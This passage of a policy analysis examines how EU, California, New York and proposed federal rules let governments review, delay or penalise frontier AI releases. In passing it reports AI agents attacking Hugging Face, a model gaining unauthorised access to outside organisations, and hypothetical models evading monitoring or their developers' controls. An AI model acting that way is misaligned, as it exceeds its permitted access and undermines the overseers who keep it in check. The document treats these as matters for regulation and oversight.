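As far as is publicly known, the Commission has so far used only the mildest of these powers. Its formal requests of 24 August went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026) adds that the requests covered copyright as well as safety and cybersecurity, and that the Commission did not name the recipients.

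The Commission has spoken more strongly than it has acted. On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to an AFP report cited by Cornelißen. By early December, no such measure, Article 92 evaluation or interim order had become public.

The October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic may test how far the powers extend before release. According to Bot Mutiny, they concern the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, and Euronews describes the question as whether it covers models that escape from testing. The EU's courts could settle this if OpenAI or Anthropic refused to answer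 on the ground that the Act does not apply and the Commission fined it, but the question stays open if the companies answer voluntarily.

Christoph uses the Digital Services Act to gauge the likely pace of enforcement. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect in August 2023, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. That record is little guide to how quickly the Commission would act in an emergency, but it suggests that an ordinary dispute over a model's safety would continue long after the model's release.

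### California

SB 53 gives Cal OES no power over releases. The office handles the filings and may accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's, but it cannot approve or reject a model or require a company to answer its questions.

The Attorney General can sue a large developer for a civil penalty if it fails to file or publish a required document, makes a misleading statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. The Act gives the Attorney General no other remedy. Legislators probably left injunctions out of the section on developers' violations deliberately, because the same Act lets employees ask a court for one if their employer retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

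The state might still obtain a court order delaying a release under other laws, which SB 53 expressly leaves intact. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits any unlawful business practice and lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop it. If a company's framework promises not to release a model that can attack power grids until outside testers have confirmed that its filters work, releasing the model without that confirmation would violate the framework and therefore SB 53. A judge could then order the company to keep its promise, which would delay the release.

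The company would object that the legislature chose penalties as the only remedy. The state has the better argument, because remedies under the Unfair Competition Law normally add to those in other statutes. But a judge can enforce only what the company has promised. If its framework commits it only to "consider" the test results before release, there is nothing to enforce, so this approach also encourages companies to write vague frameworks.

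Courts can use public nuisance law, which does not depend on the framework, to stop conduct that threatens the health or safety of a whole community. However, a judge would have to predict what people might do with a model that nobody outside the company had used. If the company planned to publish the weights, it could also argue that an order against publication restricted its freedom of speech. A court would probably want much stronger evidence than one worrying test result.

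### New York

New York's ban on operating without a disclosure statement can, at least on paper, stop a company that has not registered, but it cannot stop a registered company from releasing a dangerous model. The office has no power to refuse a statement because of what a model can do, and a statement normally remains current for two years.

Even if a company is unregistered, the office can only impose a penalty of $1,000 a day and collect any unpaid share of the office's costs, both after notice and a hearing. It cannot order the company to switch a model off. The Attorney General might be able to get such an order under section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, which allows a court to stop repeated or persistent illegality in business. Operating a model day after day without filing a statement would fit that description. The company could end the case by filing the statement.

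The same law might help the Attorney General enforce a promise in a safety framework, much as in California. A judge would probably not read it as a general ban on unsafe releases, since the final RAISE Act dropped the earlier bill's ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk.

The office probably cannot use its rulemaking power to make companies wait for its approval, but it could perhaps delay releases indirectly by requiring companies to report each planned release 30 days in advance. Under such a rule, a company that finished a model on 1 June could not lawfully release it before July unless it had reported its plans before finishing the model.

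A developer would argue that legislators decided the timing when they allowed companies to publish the transparency report on the day of deployment. It could also cite *Boreali v. Axelrod*, a 1987 case in which New York's highest court struck down a health agency's smoking rules because the agency had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. The office could answer that its rule concerned a separate report and that companies could file while still testing. A short period, such as five days, would have a better chance than 30 days because it would look more like a filing deadline and less like a waiting period.

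### A severe result two weeks before release

In the earlier example, a company sends its EU notice on 15 February 2027 and plans to release the model on 4 October. Suppose the company is registered in New York and some of the staff using the model work there. On Monday 20 September, a security firm the company has hired reports that the model can take over a power grid's control systems without human help, and that the filters meant to prevent this do not work.

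The company does not have to tell any of the three authorities that day, because its Model Report is not due until release and a bad test result is not a critical safety incident under the state laws. Suppose an employee sends the result to the AI Office, both states' attorneys general and New York's office the same afternoon.

| Date in 2027 | European Commission | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
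| 20 September | Sends an information request due in five working days; starts talks with the company | Attorney General compares the planned release with the company's framework | Office and Attorney General do the same |
| 27 September | Answers are due; evaluators could begin testing if the Commission demanded access at once | Attorney General could ask a court for a temporary order | Attorney General could ask a court for an order, having given five days' notice |
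| 30 September | Could receive the first test results | Cal OES may receive a summary of the assessment | Office may receive the same summary and could share it with federal agencies |
| 1 October | Last working day for an interim order | Court may have ruled | Court may have ruled |
| 4 October | Planned release | Transparency report due | Transparency report due |

The summaries would arrive on 30 September only if the company files quarterly and its assessment covers risk from internal use. They would add little to what the employee had already sent.

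The Commission could not complete a full evaluation in ten working days, but it might repeat the test that gave the most alarming result. If it confirmed the company's result, the Commission could ask the company to reduce the risk or hold back the model. If the company agreed to repair its filters before release, the Commission could make that commitment binding, although the formal decision might come after 4 October.

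If the company refused, the Commission would need an interim order. It would rely on the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, which the Commission believes applies from the start of pre-training. A company that intends to release a model with filters it knows have failed has probably breached that duty. The company might answer that it had broken no rule because the model was not yet on the market. The Commission could avoid that argument by waiting until the morning of 4 October and issuing the order as soon as the release began. That might expose the public for only a few hours if the model runs on the company's own servers, but if the company published the weights, people could have downloaded thousands of copies by then.

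An order would take effect immediately unless an EU court suspended it, but it would apply only to the EU market. The company could still release the model in the United States on 4 October. The release would comply with both state laws if it broke no promise in the company's framework and if the company's transparency report described the firm's result honestly.

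## Arguments for and against a mandatory waiting period

All three laws let a company release a model without waiting for a reply, but American law makes companies wait in several other fields where mistakes are hard to reverse. Throughout 2026, legislators, AI executives and their critics argued over whether frontier models need a similar waiting period.

### Waiting periods in other fields

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then usually wait 30 days. If the agencies are worried, they can make a "second request" for documents, and the companies may not merge until 30 days after supplying them. The merger can then go ahead unless the agencies persuade a court to block it.

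A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its animal results, manufacturing details and trial plan. The company may start the trial after 30 days unless the FDA imposes a "clinical hold", which it can do without a court order.

The Toxic Substances Control Act requires 90 days' notice before a company manufactures a new chemical. The Environmental Protection Agency can extend the period to 180 days. Since 2016 the company has also had to wait for the agency's decision, even if it comes late.

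| | Large mergers | First drug trials | New chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company files | Deal terms and internal documents on competition | Animal results, manufacturing details, trial plan | Identity, uses, expected volume and existing safety data |
| Usual wait | 30 days | 30 days | 90 days |
| What ends it | Silence, unless the agencies ask for more | Silence, unless the FDA imposes a hold | A decision by the EPA |
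| What the company may do meanwhile | Plan the merger, but not take control | Laboratory and animal work | Make small quantities for research |

Merger review is manageable because the agencies make second requests, which demand more information, for only about 2 or 3% of the deals reported to them. An AI regulator could also let most models through and concentrate on those that can do something no public model can. But merging companies cannot combine their businesses during the wait, which prevents the harm from beginning, whereas a wait that applied only to a model's release would let the AI company's staff use the model throughout.

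The drug rule works because the FDA has decades of experience with toxicology tests and the next step is a small trial. Tests of AI models have a much shorter record. But a limited release to a few partners would resemble a trial, and a regulator could watch what happened before the public got access.

Chemical review is a more cautionary example. Companies must hand over the safety data they have but generally do not have to run new tests first, so the EPA often estimates a chemical's toxicity from similar substances. Its reviews often run past their deadline, and companies can no longer proceed just because the deadline has passed without a decision, so the rule now works much like a licensing requirement.

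An AI waiting period would need a filing that includes real test results. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice already write such a filing, called the Model Report, but they can submit it on the day of release. A 30-day waiting period could make the report due 30 days before release.

### What the US government did in 2026

In 2026 the federal government came close to running a waiting period without a statute requiring one. President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". Developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their hacking ability.

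Officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press, but the executive order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. An unsigned draft in May had allowed 90 days of access. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that some in the industry had pushed for 14 days.

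On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been on general release for three days. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended both models entirely to comply. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead gave the model to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. Fortune reports that officials had determined that GPT-5.6's capabilities were similar to those that led to the restrictions on Anthropic. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), OpenAI said it did not believe that this kind of process "should become the long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch on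 8 July, 12 days after the limited one.

Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system and asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the EU's AI Office could demand access that a developer's arrangement with Washington forbids.

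Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which argues that the administration's steps together created a licence, though no single step did. This fits what happened to GPT-5.6. OpenAI was waiting for permission, because there was no deadline after which it could go ahead if the government had not responded. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, companies also had reason to treat the government's requests as orders.

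This episode is mixed evidence for a statutory waiting period. A review before 9 June might have spared Fable 5's users a sudden 19-day interruption. But the government published neither its tests nor its standard, so outsiders cannot tell whether either intervention prevented any harm.

### The case for a wait

The argument for a mandatory wait before release has three premises:

1. Releasing a model can cause severe harm that nobody can undo.
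2. During the wait, officials can discover a danger that the company missed or played down, and can act on it.
3. The delay costs less than the harm it prevents.

If all three are true, a government should require a wait. Each is more plausible for some models than for others.

#### Harm that nobody can undo

The first premise is clearest when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once the weights are public.

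An opponent of waiting periods could argue that a power to order withdrawal is enough for models that run on their developers' own servers, as most frontier models do. The developer can turn these models off, and Anthropic's June suspension showed that a company can do so quickly.

Withdrawing a model does not reverse what users have already done with it. Someone who used it to steal a hospital's records in the week after release still has them. But a company that can watch for misuse and stop it has a much better chance of limiting the damage than one that has published the model's weights. The irreversibility argument therefore supports a longer wait before publishing weights than before offering access through a website.

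The waiting period could also restart if a company sold access to a model and published its weights a year later. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, already lists releasing weights as an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment.

The hardest constitutional question is whether a waiting period can apply to publishing model weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. The Supreme Court required such protections for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965): a short, fixed time limit on review, a prompt court decision, and a burden on the censor to justify a ban. A 30-day wait that ended automatically would be easier to defend under that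 case than an open-ended review.

#### What officials could learn in 30 days

Most agencies, including the AI Office and Cal OES, have few people who could test a frontier model. Without testers, a waiting period might only delay the release by a month, with no response from the agency and no change to the model.

GPT-5.6 was approved only 12 days after its limited launch, which suggests that some parts of government can reach a view quickly. But the June order concerns hacking, which the NSA knows well. Officials may need much longer to judge whether a model could help with a biological weapon or evade its developer's control. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) supports a government power to block models but expects contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is still immature.

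Outside evaluators could do much of the testing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that every frontier company host evaluators with roughly the access its employees have. They would know the model before the waiting period began, so they wouldn't spend the first two weeks arranging accounts and learning how the company's tests work.

A waiting period can also help even if nobody runs new tests. In the earlier example, an employee sends regulators an alarming result on 20 September 2027, two weeks before the planned release. If a law made the company file 30 days before release, officials would already have had its Model Report for 16 days and could immediately compare the result with it.

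But officials also need the power to act on what they learn. The merger agencies can sue to block a deal, and the FDA can put a clinical trial on hold. If New York's office required 30 days' notice but could not stop a release, it would mostly gain time to review the filing.

#### The cost of waiting

A rough way to compare the costs and benefits is to ask whether

p × q × H > C

Here *p* is the chance that a model has a severe danger and the company would release it that way without the waiting period, *q* is the chance that officials find the danger and prevent the harm, *H* is the size of that harm, and *C* is the cost of the delay.

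A waiting period is hard to justify without competent reviewers, as a hypothetical example shows. If a month's delay costs the developer and its users $500 million, a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, and one model in 50 would cause one if released without a wait, officials need a 25% chance of preventing the harm for the delay to break even. If their chance is only 5%, the expected benefit is $100 million, a fifth of the cost. Nobody knows the real figures.

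A waiting period may delay a release by much less than its full length. The company in the example starts using its model internally on 23 August and plans to release it on 4 October, 42 days later. If it files its report by 4 September, a 30-day wait causes no delay. If longer testing means the report isn't ready until 27 September, the release moves to 27 October, 23 days late. A 90-day wait would push the release to at least 21 November, even if the company filed on the first day of internal use.

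A mandatory waiting period may also delay people who would use the model for defense. A bank could use a powerful new model to find and repair flaws in its software, and a delay gives criminals using another model more time to find those flaws first. The June order allows the government's 30-day period to end before other trusted partners get access, so it could postpone this work.

A better design would let selected defenders use the model during the wait. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that AI development may need pacing so that society has time to "harden" against new capabilities. Defenders with early access could use the wait to do that hardening. But each additional partner gives spies another place from which to steal or misuse the model.

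The other common objection is that a waiting period helps rivals. RANE warns that the June restrictions threaten to slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's November essay in which he puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A one-month waiting period would be a meaningful part of that lead.

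During a mandatory wait before release, developers would mainly lose sales. Research would not stop, because staff could keep using the model to build its successor. The delay would not accumulate across models either. If every release had to wait 30 days, the tenth model would still come out only 30 days later than it otherwise would. If the rule applied to every company, American companies would stay in roughly the same positions relative to one another.

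Competitive pressure is an argument for making the wait compulsory, because a company that waited voluntarily would lose customers to one that did not. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July 2026 by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes intense competitive pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development.

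#### Who controls the gate

Some critics worry more about giving a government power over releases than about the delay. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, argues that if the White House vets models before release, it can extract concessions from companies whose revenue depends on its approval. Conner gives the example of an administration secretly giving one political party early access to a model before an election. This concern is less hypothetical because the Defense Department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when the Commerce Department restricted the company's models.

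A well-drafted statute could reduce the danger. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory preclearance system without authority from Congress. Congress could require officials to publish the criteria for coverage, give written reasons and justify any order before a judge. Tech Policy Press suggests that the government keep its detailed hacking tests classified but publish a computing or capability threshold so developers know whether the rules apply to them.

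Ending the waiting period automatically would be the most helpful safeguard against officials misusing it. An official who wanted to punish a company could still start an unjustified case, but could not hold back a model indefinitely by declining to answer.

### Waiting before internal use

A waiting period before release does not address the risks of internal use. It could increase them if a company used a model internally for longer, with looser safeguards than it would apply to customers' use. One answer is to require a waiting period before internal use as well.

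In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei argues for slowing AI development but not halting it. He proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. The wait would apply only to significantly more capable models, according to the passage Lifland quotes, and an agency could extend it substantially. During the wait, the company could still test the model, and staff outside research could presumably use it.

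This would be difficult to enforce because, although a release is public, only people inside the company can see whether an engineer has asked a model to improve a training program. The rule would probably need the embedded evaluators that Amodei also proposes.

Anthropic has begun a shorter waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Separately, it delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay.

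The AI Futures Project has a mathematical model of how quickly AI might take over AI research. Lifland used the project's modelling to estimate what delays from a waiting period would achieve. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's latest model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

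| Delay | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pre-training | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later; nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait (60 to 90 days in Lifland's estimate) | Full automation of AI research about 2 months later; nearly all white-collar work about 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

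The six-week delay has little effect because Anthropic's other research continues. The wait for each new model has a larger effect because it recurs, and getting a model to researchers late also slows work on its successors. However, Gould and Bostock explain that researchers can keep working with the best model already cleared for use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

Both sets of estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they are not independent, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high. The 60-to-90-day estimate also makes the generous assumption that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. If companies could exempt small improvements, the delay would probably be shorter.

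Amodei wrote in an earlier essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A 126-day delay is about a third of a year. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) argues that the 14-day commitment is hopelessly inadequate and that developers need to stop. Lifland welcomes the commitment as practice but wants a longer period.

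These estimates are weak evidence against a short wait before release, which has a different purpose and could be useful without delaying superintelligence at all. If testers needed ten days to discover that a model's filters did not work, a ten-day wait could prevent serious harm. The estimates are, however, a reason to doubt that a wait of a few weeks would give governments time to build institutions they lack.

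### The bills in Congress

The main federal proposals would let the government stop a model through conditions and orders, but they would not require a fixed wait before every release.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in the Senate in September 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. As Kwon and Casper explain, developers would have to provide code, training data and model weights on request, and could not deploy a model if they failed to comply. A company that handed over everything could apparently release its model even if the department was still testing it. The bill defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not affect a model that only staff used. The department would also need to know that such a model existed before it could ask for it.

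The main current bill is the FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group led by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the bill would keep the states' rule on transparency reports, which developers may publish on the day they deploy a model. But the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding.

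The requirement that a risk be "imminent" may be easier to meet than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of large-scale harm. A model that could help make a biological weapon today arguably presents that risk now, even if nobody is likely to build the weapon for a year. A developer would reply that this reading makes the word "imminent" almost meaningless.

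Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, sets a higher bar for blocking a model. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

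Under that draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for an order blocking the model, and the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would have to consider the harm the order might do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would probably weigh that harm anyway, since it is the reason for the petition, but the wording favours the developer.

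| | Risk Evaluation Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops a model | A ban on deployment by developers that do not comply | An order from the Secretary of Commerce | A federal court order |
| What the government must show | The developer has not met its duties under the programme | Imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary determination is enough for a provisional order | Foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the listed scale |
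| Reach | Models leaving the developer's custody | Development, deployment and internal use | Release or use |

Under the Risk Evaluation Act, a company that had cooperated with the testing programme could probably still release the model in the example on 4 October, even though the model can take over a power grid.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers must retain a licensed verification organisation that can access their records at any time. For example, if the organisation concluded on 21 September that a model posed an imminent risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary by 24 September. A provisional order on 27 September could then delay the model's release until 11 November, unless the company fixed the model's filters sooner. The company could request an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order.

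Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have two weeks to prepare its evidence, file a petition and convince a judge. That is possible, but a judge who does not have to defer to any of the technical experts may want more time to understand what they say. A company that disputed the test could delay the case further.

Court approval makes a politically motivated order less likely, which is an important advantage after the events of June. The FRONTIER Act is meant to provide some of the same protection through hearings and judicial review after an order. It would also make its emergency procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still try to justify export controls on other grounds.

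Anthropic said it would revise its draft bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Amodei's November principles already go further. They would let the government use a defined administrative process to block releases, training and internal deployment that present an "unacceptable risk to the public". They do not require the risk to be imminent.

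LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, and their leaders have called for AI legislation. However, Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the White House may respond coolly.

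## Penalties, detection and federal pre-emption

Congress has not passed any of these bills, so a developer that fails to report to a government risks only the penalties in existing laws. A fine could reach hundreds of millions of dollars in the EU, while California's maximum penalty for one missing summary is less than a leading developer earns in an hour.

### The price of silence

Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models that intentionally or negligently break the rules. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers can be fined for failing to send a notice or for giving a wrong or misleading answer to an information request.

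California's Attorney General can ask a court for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The bill originally allowed $10 million, but legislators cut the figure to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The New York State Legislature set maximums of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. DIGIT, the office that administers New York's Act, can also charge companies $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement or uncorrected false information in one.

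Press reports put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at about $13 billion, or roughly $1.5 million an hour. The table compares the maximum penalties with that figure.

| | Maximum penalty | Compared with OpenAI's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 3% of turnover | About $390 million, or 11 days |
| California | $1 million per violation | 40 minutes |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | 40 minutes |
| New York, each later violation | $3 million | 2 hours |
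| New York, no disclosure statement for a year | $365,000 | 15 minutes |

Neither state's law specifies how to count violations. If each missing summary is a separate violation, a developer that files none for a year risks $4 million in penalties in California and $10 million in New York. If a court treated the whole year as one violation, the maximum would be $1 million in each state.

These penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that hides a critical safety incident breaks SB 53, but the law sets no penalty for doing so. The Attorney General might still sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which usually caps penalties at $2,500 per violation.

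The size of the penalty probably matters little for routine filings, because a summary costs little to write and getting caught without one would be embarrassing. It matters more when an honest summary would cause the developer trouble. Suppose a developer expects that describing a serious weakness would lead to an investigation costing it $20 million. Even if California were certain to catch the omission, a $1 million penalty would cost the developer much less than the investigation. With a $390 million fine, the expected penalty would exceed $20 million if the chance of getting caught were just over 5%. But the Commission has to consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted, so it would be unlikely to impose the maximum for one late notice.

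### How a regulator would find out

Outsiders can sometimes detect a missed EU notice by estimating a model's training compute. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes such estimates based on what is known about a model's size, training data and hardware, but they are often rough. If an estimate of 10^26 FLOP could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true figure lies between about 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26, so the model is above the EU threshold but may be below the states' threshold. With the same margin of error, a model estimated at 2 × 10^25 FLOP could be above or below the EU threshold.

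Most estimates come after release, when the notice is already months late. For a model that never leaves the company, there may be nothing to estimate. Satellite images can show how large a data centre is, but not which model it is training. Still, an estimate gives the Commission a reason to ask questions, and the Commission can designate a model that nobody reported.

The California Legislature has required the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and its developers. The department must consider whether people outside a company can verify that the law covers the company.

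New York's public list of registered developers makes it easy to notice when one of them has never sent California a summary. Cal OES then has an obvious reason to contact that developer.

An empty summary is much harder to detect because Cal OES cannot demand the assessment behind it. An official could at least compare the summary with the company's published safety framework. If the framework promises monthly assessments and the summary describes only one, the official could spot the problem without technical skill.

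The California Attorney General can use subpoenas to look beyond companies' summaries. The office served one on OpenAI at the end of September, according to its announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It was investigating the attack on Hugging Face and monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. But investigators need some reason to look at a particular company's summaries. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

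*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents SB 53 more favourably, as an approach that trusts companies to design their own safety practices and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. The sceptical description is more accurate for the internal-use summaries. Cal OES may at least be gaining expertise, since Michael Chen, who helped write the report, now works there.

### False statements

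SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading claims about the catastrophic risks of their models or how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. Neither ban mentions publication, so both should cover summaries that companies file in confidence.

The bans make an exception only for statements that are both reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose a company tells Cal OES that its monitoring works because a model failed to evade it in 500 trials, and the model evades it a month later. If the trials were well designed, the exception protects the company. If engineers had warned that the model could tell when they were testing it, the exception may not apply, because relying on the result may have been unreasonable even if managers sincerely believed it.

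New York copied both the bans and the exception. The EU can fine a provider for misleading answers to its information requests, and a notice with a false compute figure would probably breach Article 52.

### Who can safely speak up

An employee is the likeliest person to know that a summary is misleading. The three jurisdictions protect different people.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's general labour law | EU whistleblower directive |
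|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and some others |
| What they may report | Violations of the Act; specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Breaches of the EU laws it covers, including the AI Act |
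| Whom they may tell | The Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, and covered colleagues who can investigate | A supervisor or a public body, usually after trying to alert the employer | The employer or an authority; in some cases the public |

SB 53 protects a safety tester who reports that a summary omits an alarming result, but probably not an engineer who trained the model and has no responsibility for its risks. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a violation, such as a missing summary. Neither law clearly protects the engineer for reporting a danger that breaks no law, such as an alarming test result that the company has handled lawfully.

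Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections before the bill passed, even though developers use outside firms to test their models. The Act also doesn't list Cal OES as a recipient of protected reports, so an employee who doubts a summary sent to Cal OES would be safer writing to the Attorney General.

SB 53 gives fairly strong protection to the whistleblowers it covers. An employee who sues need only show that their report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

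The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general whistleblower law protects some contractors whom SB 53 leaves out. The EU whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. An engineer in San Francisco could still have trouble using it, because it takes effect through national laws that may not bind an American employer. SB 53 would not fill that gap, since its list of recipients for protected reports does not include foreign regulators.

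### Alleged breaches in 2026

By early December 2026, no court or authority had publicly found a developer in breach of the EU or California law. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 twice.

In February, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had apparently released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the framework required special safeguards for such models to prevent behaviour such as deception or sabotage of safety research.

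OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also operate independently for long periods. Its tests, backed by expert judgement, had not shown that GPT-5.3-Codex could, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Attorney General's office declined to confirm or deny an investigation.

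SB 53's good-faith exception would not help OpenAI here, because it covers misleading statements, not failures to follow a framework. A court would have to decide what the framework required.

The September allegation is simpler. In its May framework, OpenAI promised to rate each new model from tier one to tier three on each of four kinds of risk. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no such tiers. OpenAI did publish assessments under its older Preparedness Framework, but that framework does not cover loss of control, one of the four risks.

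OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the May document as an explanation of how its practices fit regulatory requirements. That answer is weak if the May document is the framework SB 53 requires, because a company must follow that framework. If OpenAI assigned the tiers but left them out of its transparency reports, those reports may have been incomplete. If it never assigned them, it probably broke the framework. Three violations would cost it at most $3 million.

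Both allegations concern public documents. No one has publicly alleged a breach involving an EU notice or an internal-use summary, but this is weak evidence that companies are complying with those duties, because the Midas Project could not have checked them in the same way. California also sued OpenAI in November over cybersecurity incidents (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026), but Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the July hack.

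### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois has enacted the same duty to summarise internal risk. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California and New York. Large developers must send the state's emergency management agency a summary every quarter or on another schedule the agency accepts.

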